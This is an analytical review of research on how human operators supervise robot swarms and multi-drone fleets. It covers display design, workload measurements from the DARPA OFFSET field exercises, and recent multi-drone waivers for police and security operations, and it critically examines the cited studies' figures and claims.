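An operator can tell whether a swarm is settling or stuck only if the display shows the difference. Showing every robot's position uses radio bandwidth, and the operator must work out what the group is doing from dozens of moving symbols. A summary, such as the group's centre and average heading, is easier to send and read, and may also suit people better. *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms* cites simulations by Brown in which people managed a swarm's collective state significantly better than its individual members. It also cites research in which performance dropped once people controlled more than six or seven objects individually. But a summary leaves out what each robot is doing, which is sometimes the most important information.

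### Thirty robots at three levels of detail

In *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues tested how much an operator needs to see. Twenty-five people guided 30 simulated robots across open ground with a coloured target in each of six regions. After ten minutes, they had to say which target was in which region. They could send the robots towards a point or stop them. As in the latency experiment by Walker and colleagues, the robots misjudged the direction at first, often by 60 degrees or more, and had to settle on a shared one. The displayed positions were also typically about a metre off.

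Each person used three displays:

- With low bandwidth, one robot at a time reported its position and heading. The screen kept the last 21 reports, in which some robots appeared several times and others not at all.
- With medium bandwidth, the robots pooled their data over their own radio network. The screen showed an ellipse around their average position, which indicated how spread out they were, and a figure for how much their headings differed. Up to four robots could also report every half second, so that groups that had broken away still appeared.
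- With high bandwidth, every robot reported every half second.

In *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues* (Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, 2012), operators did poorly with low bandwidth and well with medium and high bandwidth. With low bandwidth they gave fewer commands (p < .03), probably because they had to wait for enough reports to see what the swarm was doing. The swarm's radio links were also weaker with low bandwidth than with medium (p < .01) or high (p < .05), but did not differ significantly between medium and high.

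The summary probably served as well as the full picture because the task depended only on where the group was, how spread out it was, and whether the robots agreed on a direction. Operators who saw 30 separate symbols had to judge all of this by eye. Some participants discovered that sending the robots to a point near the swarm's centre pulled them together. They gave commands more often, so frequent commands were associated with a better-connected swarm (p < .001), although the instructions had warned of the opposite. To use this trick, an operator needs to know where the centre is but not where each robot is.

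This result may not hold for tasks in which individual robots matter. All 30 robots were interchangeable, there were no obstacles, and nobody had to rescue a particular robot. In a collapsed building, the average position of a swarm may be inside a wall, and a robot with a victim on camera matters more than the others. The summary also relied on good radio links among the robots, since it reduced only the traffic to the operator.

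The measure of connectivity also left out robots that broke away from the main group. Nunnally and colleagues calculated it for the largest connected group, as long as that group contained more than half of the robots. A swarm of 30 could therefore lose 14 robots without affecting the score, and single robots did break away "early and often".

### What an average can hide

Suppose 30 drones have split into two tight groups of 15, 40 metres apart. Their average position is halfway between the groups, where there are no drones, and the standard deviation of their positions is 20 metres. Drones spread evenly along a line about 69 metres long could have the same average and standard deviation, so an ellipse based on these two values would look the same in both cases.

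Average headings have the same problem. If half the drones fly 30 degrees left of north and the other half fly 30 degrees right, the average heading is due north, although no drone is flying that way. The standard deviation is 30 degrees. In the bandwidth experiment, it was about 60 degrees just after a command and then fell as the robots' headings converged, so a reading of 30 could also come from a healthy swarm that is still settling. The operator can wait to see whether the figure falls, but if the swarm has split, the groups move further apart in the meantime. The medium display combined a summary with separate reports, which were included to reveal such splits.

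A lost drone is even easier to miss. If a drone 10 metres from the centre of a group of 30 stops reporting, the group's average position shifts by 34 centimetres, which is less than the position error of a single robot in the experiment. A count of the drones still reporting would show the loss.

How a designer calculates a summary also determines which failures it can reveal. *Extreme Scalability*, a US Army report (Haas, Fields and colleagues, 2010), describes a simulated swarm that surrounds a convoy in a ring, and two ways of measuring whether the swarm covers the convoy. One method found the largest gap between neighbours on the ring. The other, which needed less computing, checked whether a rectangle drawn around the swarm contained one drawn around the convoy. If twelve robots stand at the hours of a clock face and those at one and two o'clock fail, the largest gap grows from 30 to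 90 degrees, but the rectangle around the swarm stays the same. The map in the project's control interface would not show the gap either, because it displayed the entire swarm as a red circle.

Summaries can also reach an operator through sound and touch. In the first *Extreme Scalability* report (Haas, Fields and colleagues, 2009), 16 people responded to visual, audible, tactile or combined signals about a convoy swarm's speed, strength, capability and dispersion. They responded faster to the combined signals. This is useful for an operator who is looking elsewhere, but a fast response shows only that the operator noticed the signal, and they may not have understood what had happened to the swarm. A tactile signal for dispersion still combines all the robots' positions into one value, so it can hide the same failures as an ellipse on a screen.

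### Robots in relation to one another

A group of robots can fail even when every robot works, because the robots are in the wrong places relative to each other. Elmaliah (2004), in *Single-Operator Control of Multi-Robot Teams*, built a display called the relation tool to help an operator spot this problem, and tested it on Sony's AIBO robot dogs. The tool draws each robot as a dot and joins the dots with lines, so the operator can see whether the group has the right shape.

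In the first task, two robots pushed a bar across the floor. One adjusted its own speed, and the participant drove the other. If one robot pushed too fast, the bar turned, which was hard to see from the two robots' cameras. The relation tool showed a level line when the robots were side by side. Nineteen people tried the cameras alone, the tool alone, and both together. The bar stayed significantly straighter with the tool alone than with the cameras alone (p < .014). The angle error also varied much less between people, with a standard deviation of 0.8 degrees for the tool alone, 0.9 for both, and 7.1 for the cameras alone.

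In the second task, 25 people drove the lead robot in a triangle of three while the other two followed by themselves. The tool showed each follower's angle and distance from the leader. A follower's dot grew when that robot began to lose sight of the leader, and a dashed line marked the limit of its sensor range. Operators could therefore slow down before the formation broke.

On all three courses, followers lost the leader significantly less often when operators had the tool. The table gives the standard deviation across operators of the number of losses.

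| Course | Three cameras | Three cameras and the tool | Leader's camera and the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 319 | 33 | 7 |
| One obstacle | 142 | 51 | 51 |
| Two obstacles | 145 | 67 | 139 |

The value of 319 is so high that one or two operators with very many losses probably account for most of it. The tool may therefore have helped mainly by preventing such heavy losses.

On the hardest course, operators did best with all three cameras and the tool, but they did not finish significantly faster than with the cameras alone (p = .48). Elmaliah suggests that they used the followers' cameras to see the obstacles the robots were passing. But in a separate count of seven operators' collisions, operators had the fewest with the leader's camera and the tool on every course, including this one, so it is unclear why they did best with all three cameras.

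Once an operator knows that a robot is stuck, the rest of the team can help find it. Elmaliah had the other robots start searching where the stuck robot should have been in the formation, while the operator watched their cameras and could take over any of them. In tests with 21 people, this shortened the search, but only when operators could switch between robots quickly. When switching was slow, a robot could turn away from the stuck one before the operator had control.

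The relation tool works only if someone has decided beforehand what the right shape is. This is easy for a triangle but much harder for a swarm spreading out among obstacles, where many arrangements are equally good. The tool also does not show where the group is going, so the robots may form a perfect triangle while heading for the wrong place.

### When the number of drones changes

If a display shows every drone, the operator still has to notice when one disappears. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, using seven-second clips of drones flocking across a map. Each drone was one of four colours, and one drone vanished two to four seconds into the clip. Participants then named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. Guessing the colour would be right about a quarter of the time.

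Two online studies mainly tested whether the size of the previous swarm affects how people cope with the current one. In the first, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the size stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. Each possible pair of consecutive sizes occurred four times in the first study and three times in the second, for totals of 100 and 75 clips, excluding the warm-up. The baseline for each size was a clip that followed another of the same size.

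Accuracy showed no clear pattern after the swarm grew or shrank by two or four drones. Workload ratings were at or below the baseline after a small increase and generally at or above it after a small decrease, so people tended to rate ten drones as easier after eight than after twelve. Hunt and colleagues conclude that a gradual increase helps operators adjust, while some of the workload from a larger swarm remains after it shrinks.

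After the number of drones changed by eight, the differences in workload largely disappeared, but participants identified the missing drone less accurately after an increase and more accurately after a decrease. This pattern seemed to continue with changes of twelve. Participants also reported slightly more surprise at increases (about 2.3 on a five-point scale) than at decreases (1.9).

Hunt and colleagues interpret the large changes as a shock that resets the operator's mental state, and suggest adding drones a few at a time but removing many at once. The evidence for this is weak. They predicted that larger changes would move workload further from the baseline. The opposite happened, yet they count the prediction as supported. The paper also reports no significance tests. A simpler explanation for the small changes is that people may stay close to the rating they have just given. Someone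 who has rated eight drones as a 3 may give ten drones a 3 as well, without any lasting effect on their actual workload.

Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often report a failed drone and that real operators spend more of their time assigning tasks and solving new problems. The drop in accuracy after a large increase in the number of drones may be the more useful result, because it suggests that an operator is most likely to miss a lost drone just after reinforcements arrive.

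### Fifteen drones on a virtual table

*FleetScape* uses a headset to show the operator a three-dimensional miniature of the buildings and drones, a flat map, and a board listing each drone's status. The operator can still see the real room, unlike in virtual-reality interfaces such as the one used in the OFFSET field exercises. The operator can zoom in on one drone and steer it or change its route while the others continue by themselves. An early version automatically centred the view on the selected drone and followed it, but pilots lost track of the rest of the mission, so the designers made the transition gentler.

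Six experienced pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting five buildings, in seven-minute sessions. The simulation stopped three times per session and hid the display while the pilots answered questions about the mission and the drones. A score of 1 means all answers were right.

| Average | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
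| Awareness of drone status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.67 | 6.1 | 4.83 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The paper puts the limit at around ten drones, close to the fan-out of 10.6 that the researchers calculated from earlier timings and regard as an upper bound. But awareness of drone status had already fallen sharply at ten drones and hardly changed with more drones. If the operator needs to know about low batteries and lost GPS signals, the limit is somewhere between five and ten. Most of the professional pilots considered five realistic for actual flights.

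The lower output per drone with 15 drones may have less to do with the pilots than with a shortage of points left to inspect, since the drones together covered about 480 of the 532 points.

One part of mission awareness, knowing which buildings had drones working on them, improved from 0.65 to 0.80 as the fleet grew. The researchers credit the display, but the question probably also became easier, because with 15 drones and five buildings the right answer is often "all of them". Operators' understanding of how many buildings had finished surfaces, however, fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

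All these figures are rough because there were only six pilots. The experiment did not include another interface, so it cannot show whether the virtual table works better than an ordinary screen.

### Does knowing more lead to better results?

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for testing whether a display gives operators the information they need. Designers first list what the operator must perceive, understand and anticipate. They then write questions about the items on that list, build the interface, and compare people's answers with how well they do the task.

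They tried this with 31 people and 20 simulated robots searching for a target. On a tablet, participants marked dangerous areas that the robots could not detect, and swiped to push nearby robots in a direction. The dangers were scattered, moving or spreading. Each person did a five-minute task with each kind of danger, then repeated all three. Each task stopped twice, and at each stop the screen was hidden while participants answered 14 questions.

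Wattearachchi and colleagues measured performance as the distance from the target to the centre of the surviving robots, so smaller was better. On the second attempt, the median distance fell from 7.8 to 2.5 metres with scattered dangers but rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres with moving ones, and both changes were significant. With spreading dangers, the improvement from 18.3 to 11.9 metres was not significant (p = .14). They conclude that people can learn the interface, although the result for moving dangers contradicts this.

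On second attempts, people who answered more questions correctly got the robots closer to the target (the correlation between score and distance was −0.61). The link was stronger for questions about perceiving (−0.64) and anticipating (−0.60) than for those about understanding (−0.32). However, Wattearachchi and colleagues focused on second attempts partly because more of the correlations were significant there, so the link may be less reliable than it looks.

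Participants' ratings of their own awareness did not correlate significantly with performance. According to the paper, these ratings rose with the number of correct answers, but the reported correlation is −0.51, which would mean that people who answered more questions correctly rated themselves less aware. Either the description or the reported correlation must be wrong.

The performance measure is also an average and can hide the same failures as a summary display. Two groups of robots on opposite sides of the target, each 20 metres away, would get a perfect score of zero. The measure excluded robots disabled by the dangers, so an operator could lose 15 of the 20 and still score well if the other five reached the target. Wattearachchi and colleagues analyse such losses in a separate paper.

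### Settings that no longer fit the mission

These displays show where the robots are, whether they agree with each other, or whether they keep to a given shape. None shows whether the algorithm and settings chosen before the mission still suit it, and a swarm can look fine on every display while following a rule that has become a poor choice. Even the predictive display that Walker and colleagues tested for delayed signals did not show what the robots would do under a different rule.

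In *FleetScape*, a drone on autopilot normally stops and waits for help when its position is uncertain by more than 1 metre. If ten drones stop between tall buildings, the pilot can see that their GPS signals are poor, but not whether a limit of 1.5 metres would have been safe. Each drone also chooses the nearest unfinished surface with the fewest drones on it. The table shows which surface it chose, but not whether another rule would finish the buildings sooner. One pilot placed extra waypoints before take-off because he expected the default behaviour to cause trouble with 15 drones. Three pilots wanted to plan more before the mission, and one of them said that knowing where each drone would start would help him decide where to focus.

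A display could at least compare the assumptions behind the settings with what the robots measure. If an operator had chosen settings assuming the radio network would lose 5% of its messages, and the drones were losing 20%, the screen could show both values side by side. The operator would then know that the assumption was wrong, but not which settings to use instead.

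## One commander and 100 robots: the DARPA OFFSET field exercises

Most of the experiments on controlling teams and swarms used simulated robots. In 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme with real ones, called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET). *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*, by Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023), describes the programme's aim as developing groups of up to 250 aerial and ground robots to help small infantry units in cities. *GURU* describes another DARPA programme, CODE, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, sometimes without radio links or GPS.

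OFFSET is best known for the claim that one person can supervise 100 robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker made this claim in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). All three worked on Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics (CCAST), one of the programme's two main teams. The defence contractor Raytheon BBN led CCAST, with Oregon State University and the company SIFT as partners.

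The exercises took place in mock towns where the US Army practises urban combat. DARPA planned six, but the fifth never happened. All the workload figures come from the sixth, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The mock town there has 43 buildings of one to five storeys in an area of about 350 by 285 metres.

CCAST had hoped to bring at least 250 robots. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports an actual fleet of 183, made up of 139 small multi-rotor drones and 44 ground robots that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. CCAST calls the fleet a swarm, but it works more like a team because a central program, the dispatcher, gives each robot its task.

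### What the team decided before launch

DARPA placed printed tags around the town to represent entrances, intelligence, explosives, enemy fighters and high-value targets. Some tags had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "neutralise" a nearby robot, which put it out of the game until a medic revived it. The robots had to find the medics first. In a typical mission, the robots gathered intelligence, then located a high-value target and secured it.

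Before each shift, the team used planning software and a simulator to build a mission plan from a library of tactics, which are plays like those in the RoboFlag experiments. The most common tactic, "Surveil", sends five drones to a building, four to film its sides and one to film its roof. A tactic could start immediately, after another had finished, or when the commander gave a signal. Once the robots were switched on in the launch area, the software assigned them to roles in the plan.

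The team also had to decide how far apart to place the robots and how many to launch at once. The robots' GPS positions could be off by 5 metres, and the launch area was small. Brown and Adams calculated that only 206 of a planned 240 robots would fit into the area they expected at Fort Campbell if the team kept its own safety distances.

They then simulated 60 drones inspecting 12 buildings, spaced 2 to 5 metres apart and launched in one to six waves. They recorded how often and for how long drones were blocked, or unable to find a free route. At Fort Campbell, a spacing of 2 metres led to the fewest blockages because drones stuck over the launch area never got far enough to be blocked anywhere else. However, total time blocked was higher than at 4 or 5 metres, so the number of blockages alone was a poor basis for choosing a spacing.

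The best number of waves depended on the targets. In simulations of another training town, three waves led to the fewest blockages for one set of 12 buildings, and four or six waves led to more. For a different set of 12 buildings in the same town, blockages kept falling up to four waves. The team could find the best number only by simulating the particular plan, and a late change of targets could make that number a poor choice.

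### Commanding from a headset

The commander worked on the second floor of a cinder-block building and could hear the drones take off but not see them. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, like a military sand table, and used two hand controllers to turn, move and enlarge the model. Pointing at a robot brought up its type, equipment, battery level, radio link, current task and planned route. Panels to the left and right listed the tactics under way and the known hazards.

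To start the mission, the commander loaded the plan and triggered its signals, which appeared as buttons above the model. For anything outside the plan, the commander chose a tactic from a menu, pointed to a building or drew an area, and accepted or adjusted the default settings. The commander could pick individual robots, pick a labelled group, or let the dispatcher choose the nearest suitable robots that were free.

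Each drone autonomously climbed to a random height between 25 and 50 metres, planned its route around buildings and other drones, and flew back when its task was done or its battery ran low. The dispatcher could send another drone to take over an unfinished task.

One of the two commanders said there was no real way to amend the mission plan once it was running, even if new intelligence or threats appeared. The commanders had to respond by issuing separate tactics, so anything the planners had not foreseen added to their work during the mission.

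### The shift on 16 November

DARPA had invited visitors to watch about the first half hour on 16 November, and CCAST wanted to deploy every working robot immediately. The launch area held 81 drones and 10 ground robots.

At 10:00 the commander loaded the plan and, within seconds, started eight Surveil tactics, each covering several buildings. Many drones blocked one another. Commanders usually wait, because a blocked robot keeps looking for a route by itself. In the first hour of this shift, 195 blockages lasted less than 30 seconds, and very few lasted more than a minute. But with visitors watching, the commander intervened early. A commander can stop a blocked drone and give it a new task, or "nudge" it, which makes it change height and look for a route again. The commander's estimated workload rose above the overload threshold at around 10:03.

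It peaked at 10:07, when the commander was trying to work out which robots were still stuck over the launch area and whether the returning ones had completed their tasks or been neutralised. By 10:15 most of the drones were back. A team member walked among them with a Bluetooth device that revived them, and others changed their batteries. Meanwhile, the commander prepared new orders, then issued 14 tactics between 10:19 and 10:20. Just before 10:35, the commander issued one tactic meant for nearly 60 robots.

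The longest overload of this shift began at 10:43, after the visitors had left, and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. During it, the commander tried to work out how many robots were still active, how many were neutralised and how many drones needed new batteries. As at 10:07, the difficulty was finding out what had happened to the robots rather than telling them what to do.

### When the automation could not choose the robots

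The next day, the longest overload of the exercise occurred when hardly any robots were moving. Winds gusted to 28 miles per hour and the radio network kept failing. By 12:44 the team had tested only two drones. For the next 4 minutes and 15 seconds, the commander was above the threshold while trying to issue tactics through a system that the team was restarting. Later in the shift, drones of the oldest model began falling out of the sky, and the commander could not order the others back until position data resumed.

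Both commanders said that having to pick robots one by one, when they could not trust the dispatcher's choice, added to their workload. Some shifts mixed real robots with virtual ones, which existed only in the simulator but looked much the same to the commander. The dispatcher would assign either kind, so when real drones had to stay on the ground, the commander had to search the launch area for virtual ones. A mistake could have endangered people nearby. One commander described feeling "red lined" in these situations.

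If a commander has to check and select each drone, the command complexity of sending drones to a building rises from O(1) to O(*n*). Precise positioning was also laborious. To neutralise some targets, a commander had to place a waypoint within about two feet of a tag's estimated position, and allow for errors in the positions of both the tag and the robot.

The radio network also delayed the commanders' information. At one point, the team continued to issue orders while position data was at least half a minute old, which the same commander described as "flying blind".

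### How the researchers measured workload

About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate, from 1 to 7, their stress, fatigue and five components of workload (cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical). After the exercise, each commander said how much each component had contributed to their overall workload.

The commander also wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these data to estimate the components separately, mostly with neural networks that worked from the last 30 seconds of data. It combined the components into an overall score with equal weights:

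overall workload = 100 × (measured components + average values for missing components) / 70.4

The value 70.4 is the highest total in the computer model that supplied the average values. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload, and scores of 25 or less as underload. The overload threshold came from earlier work and matched the one in the modelling software. The neural networks and average values came from a laboratory study in which people supervised one simulated aircraft.

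The workload estimates relied on incomplete sensor data. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so visual workload was always an average value from the model. Speech data were missing for half of the 12 shifts. The noise meter failed repeatedly, and even in the five shifts with usable readings, only 21.9% were good. The researchers replaced the rest with random values around the average. These noise values affected the estimates of both auditory and cognitive workload.

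The score could therefore be too low when the commander had too much to look at, which is a serious gap because Adams and colleagues expect visual workload to be a main contributor. It could also be too high when the commander was nervous. At 10:00 on 16 November, the algorithm put physical workload at 61, but the commander rated it 2 out of 7. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the commander was under heavy stress, which probably inflated the estimate by raising heart rate and breathing.

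The commanders' own ratings are inconclusive. At 10:43 that day, the algorithm's overall workload score was about 61, but the commander's ratings came to 39 on the same scale, one of the lowest values of the shift. Ratings taken every ten minutes can also miss short peaks. On 17 November, the rating due at 12:40, during a period of high estimated workload, was missed because of a distraction.

### "Frequently" and 3% of the time

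Adams and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2023 paper that the commanders' workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently", and in the introduction that only 3.2% of the workload estimates were in overload. In a September 2024 news article from Oregon State University, *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams says that workload crossed the threshold frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time". *GURU* mentions the repeated crossings but not how little time they took up.

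The two descriptions are compatible because one is about how often the score rose above 60 and the other is about how long it stayed there. The 377 overload estimates, at five seconds each, add up to about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. If each spell of overload had lasted one minute, the commanders would have crossed the threshold about 31 times, or nearly twice an hour. Eight of the 12 shifts had at least one overload estimate.

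The average also hides how unevenly the overload was spread.

| Period in November 2021 | Estimates | In overload | Share | Time in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1% | 31 minutes |
| The eight shifts at Fort Campbell | 10,211 | 300 | 2.9% | 25 minutes |
| 16 November, whole shift | 1,648 | 127 | 7.7% | 11 minutes |
| 16 November, while visitors watched | 432 | 70 | 16.2% | 6 minutes |
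| 17 November, first shift | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% | 6 minutes |

(Adams and colleagues seem to have got their slightly higher share by dividing the 377 estimates by the 11,804 that were not in overload.) The other four shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual robots, because it was raining.

The share also depends heavily on the threshold. The average score was about 47, and scores typically varied by 6 or 7 points. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.4, about 2% would be above 60 and about 9% above 55. If the average value used for visual workload made every score five points too low, the effect would be the same as setting the threshold five points too high. The 3% figure is therefore good evidence that estimated workload was usually well below its peaks, but weaker evidence that the commanders were seldom overloaded.

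### Which robots count towards the 100

The accounts of OFFSET give several numbers of robots, which count different things.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | the programme's goal | Walker and colleagues |
| 183 | all of CCAST's real robots at the final exercise | Brown and Adams |
| 140 | real robots in the launch area on the afternoon of 18 November, with two commanders | Adams and colleagues |
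| 110 | different robots deployed in that shift | Adams and colleagues |
| 103 | different robots, real and virtual, deployed on 16 November by one commander | Adams and colleagues |
| 74 | different real robots deployed in the first 35 minutes on 16 November | Adams and colleagues |

The figure of 103 counts every robot that took part at some point in the two hours, not the number active at once. It includes some that were not real, since only 91 real robots were in the launch area. While the visitors watched, at most 74 real robots can have been in action together, and probably fewer, because many were neutralised early.

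On 17 November, one commander had more than 100 robots carrying out tasks at once, although all of them were virtual. The plan for that day had included 118 real robots, but the wind and the radio network prevented this. Virtual robots still require the commander to make choices and keep track of tasks, but they can't block each other in the air, fall out of the sky or hurt anyone.

Oregon State University states in the news article that the researchers deployed up to 250 robots at once. CCAST did not have that many real robots, so the figure must either include virtual ones or be the programme's goal. The published figures support a claim that one commander deployed several dozen real robots at once and had about 90 available during a shift.

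### What the rest of the team did

Only two people served as commander in the final exercise. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017, and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. The team completed 20 shifts during the exercise and collected workload data in 12, seven with one commander and five with the other. These results can show that a highly trained person can do the job, but not how many people could learn it or how long they would need.

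Only the commander gave the robots orders, but the mission would have stopped without other people's work. They placed the robots in the launch area, changed drone batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, revived neutralised drones and watched for danger on the ground. Someone else ran the dispatcher, and the experimenter passed on radio messages.

Another team member also told the commander which plans and tactics to issue, for example to inspect a particular building, so the commander did not make every decision about what the robots should do next. The commanders found these conversations tiring, especially when the other person switched quickly between asking for information and giving new tasks. Without this colleague, a commander would have been interrupted less but would have had more decisions to make.

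The exercise had no comparison condition, such as the same mission run with 25, 50 and 100 robots, or with one and two commanders. The number of robots changed from shift to shift, along with the weather, the mission, the commander and the state of the radio network. The last shift had two commanders and no overload, but the researchers collected data from only one of them. That commander felt that sharing the work had lowered their workload, while the other, who was responsible for the mission plan, felt that it had raised theirs.

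Adams and colleagues write that the commanders successfully completed the missions, but don't report how many targets the robots found or secured, or what would have counted as failure. The stated objective on 16 November was to deploy every robot and keep activity high while visitors watched. A team can do that without finding anything useful. Without a required level of performance, this exercise cannot measure fan-out.

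### Adams's replies

Julie Adams, the paper's first author, said in the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that high workload lasted three to five minutes and then fell. She said that sustained overload wears people out and makes them less able to supervise safely. The measurements support this duration, as the longest recorded spell lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. But a short overload can still matter if it coincides with an emergency, as some did on 17 November.

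Adams also said that the commanders never felt unable to continue. This is hard to reconcile with one commander's report of feeling "red lined", which was in answer to a question about whether overload had ever prevented them from keeping up their performance. Perhaps that commander could continue, but less effectively. The other commander reported no such effect on performance, only physical fatigue towards the end of shifts longer than three hours.

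She was not surprised that one person could supervise so many robots, since the robots could solve many problems by themselves. She said workload rose while a commander prepared a play, dropped once the play was issued, and hardly changed when the commander started a ready-made mission plan. The commanders' comments fit this account, although one described great anxiety at the start of a mission because a single wrong signal could have serious consequences.

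Adams called the results a first step towards collecting more data, not a final solution. This claim is more modest than the paper's answer to the question in its title, and the evidence supports it better.

### A comparison with delivery drones

Adams's group later made the missing comparison, but in a simulator. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), pilots from the drone delivery company Wing supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas. Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions, the first with a target of 25–30 drones in the air and the second with 80–100. Other aircraft approached during the sessions, and the weather turned bad near the end. This time the pilots wore eye trackers so the researchers could measure visual workload.

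Overall workload did not differ significantly between the conditions and generally stayed in the normal range. The pilots had good to very good situation awareness. The researchers conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse.

This conclusion is too strong. Only six pilots took part, which makes it easy to miss a real difference, and all of them had the larger number of drones in their second session, when they had more practice. The researchers had also chosen factors they expected to have little effect, to get a baseline for a later study.

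The result may reflect the task more than a general ability to supervise 100 drones. Wing's drones delivered packages by themselves while the pilots watched for other aircraft and bad weather. If the weather became dangerous, the pilot was supposed to pause the whole operation, which takes the same effort for 30 drones as for 100. The OFFSET commanders also had to find out which robots had failed, choose new targets and sometimes select robots one at a time. For their second study, the researchers planned to vary conditions they expected to make supervision harder, such as the size and geographical variety of the area.

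## Multi-drone control in service, 2025–2026

Some operators now direct several drones at once as part of their normal work. In Ukraine, soldiers use a multi-drone control system to carry cargo at the front. *Multi-drone control* (2026), a November news release from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes how it works. The operator marks an area on a map, and software computes routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, which the enemy can jam. The operator switches between them with one click in a single interface and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

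Marking the area is an O(1) command, but the last stage is O(*n*) because each drone has to be steered separately for a few minutes. The ministry does not explain what happens when several drones reach that stage together. A person can steer only one at a time, so the others presumably have to wait.

Suppose each delivery drone needs *m* minutes of manual control, and the drones arrive *s* minutes apart, where *s* is shorter than *m*. Then

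waiting time of drone *k* = (*k* − 1)(*m* − *s*)

If five drones each need three minutes of the operator's time and arrive one minute apart, the fifth waits eight minutes, and the total wait for all five is 20 minutes. If they arrive three minutes apart, none waits. In both cases the operator finishes the last delivery 15 minutes after the first drone arrives, so spacing the drones out saves battery without delaying the last delivery. But the operator has to choose the spacing before take-off, and wind or a detour can still make two drones arrive at the same time.

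The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says the system helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month. It does not say how many deliveries, drones or operators were involved, and the battalion may also have had more drones or better weather that month. The ministry is working to expand use of the technology, so it has a reason to publicise a good result.

### One pilot and four police drones

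The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive its limit of one small drone per pilot if automation and monitoring reduce the risk. Las Vegas police received approval for four drones per pilot in September 2025, and the New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026. In March, the trade publication DroneXL (2026) reported 12 more approvals for police departments and sheriff's offices, including those of New York City and San Francisco. Its source was Skydio, which makes the drones and did not include the conditions of each waiver in its announcement.

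Skydio describes a streamlined approval process, but FAA officials sound more cautious. In *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, Zoldi reports from a panel of these officials that the agency still reviews multi-drone police operations case by case and typically limits them to about four drones per pilot. Applicants have to show that going from one drone to three does not make a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground more likely, and that the pilot keeps track of the situation as workload rises.

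Skydio's sponsored article *The BVLOS revolution continues* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight") describes how a pilot controls multiple drones. The pilot chooses a destination, and the software finds a route around terrain and buildings. One screen shows all the drones on a map, with live video from each, and the pilot can click to take manual control of any of them. A drone returns by itself if its battery runs low or it loses its radio link.

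With one click, the pilot can also order all the drones to pause, descend or return. But the same command may not suit all of them. If a helicopter approaches one drone, ordering the whole fleet to descend also disturbs the other three, which may be filming other incidents. The pilot can avoid this by commanding only the drone in danger, but first must work out which one that is.

A pilot controlling four drones may also have fewer than four emergencies to watch. Skydio's two examples of police use each involve two drones. In one, a fresh drone relieves another whose battery is low. In the other, a new call comes in as the pilot is finishing an earlier one. In both cases, one of the drones is mostly travelling by itself. Skydio's examples with four drones are inspections and patrols that follow pre-programmed routes.

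The Las Vegas police made over 10,000 drone flights in 2025, according to DroneXL, or about 27 a day. If each flight lasted 20 minutes, the drones spent a total of about nine hours a day in the air, so on average less than one was flying at a time. Emergency calls come in bursts, so flights will sometimes overlap, but pilots may be slow to gain experience flying four drones at once.

Skydio's summary of the Las Vegas approval, *Part 107 Certificate of Waiver*, lists some of the approval's limits. The drones must stay within three miles and can fly above 200 feet only within 50 feet of a structure. They need a parachute to fly over people. These limits make a collision or a falling drone less dangerous, but do not make four drones easier for the pilot to supervise.

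### What one certificate requires

The FAA's conditions for Enhanced Patrol, a private security company, provide more detail, although those for the police may differ. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) allows one pilot to fly up to six drones from August 2026. Its main conditions on monitoring and emergencies are as follows:

| Stage | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Before the flight | Survey the site and check the radio signal along the whole route. Plan the route as waypoints. Test the geofence (a software boundary that keeps drones inside the permitted area) and the system for ending a flight safely. |
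| During the flight | Display each drone's position, height, speed, direction, battery and signal strength. Alert the pilot if a drone performs poorly, leaves its area or loses its link, or if there is an intrusion. |
| After a failure | A drone that loses its link follows a set route to regain it, and then a set procedure if that fails. Each drone has an independent system for a safe recovery if the control system fails. |

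Much of this control is programmed before take-off. The drones normally follow planned routes, but the pilot may fly manually "as necessary".

The certificate also requires that a failure in one system not interfere with any other drone. Engineers can meet much of this requirement with separate radios and recovery systems, but all six drones still share one pilot. A pilot absorbed in one failure neglects the other five, even if the drones are not technically connected.

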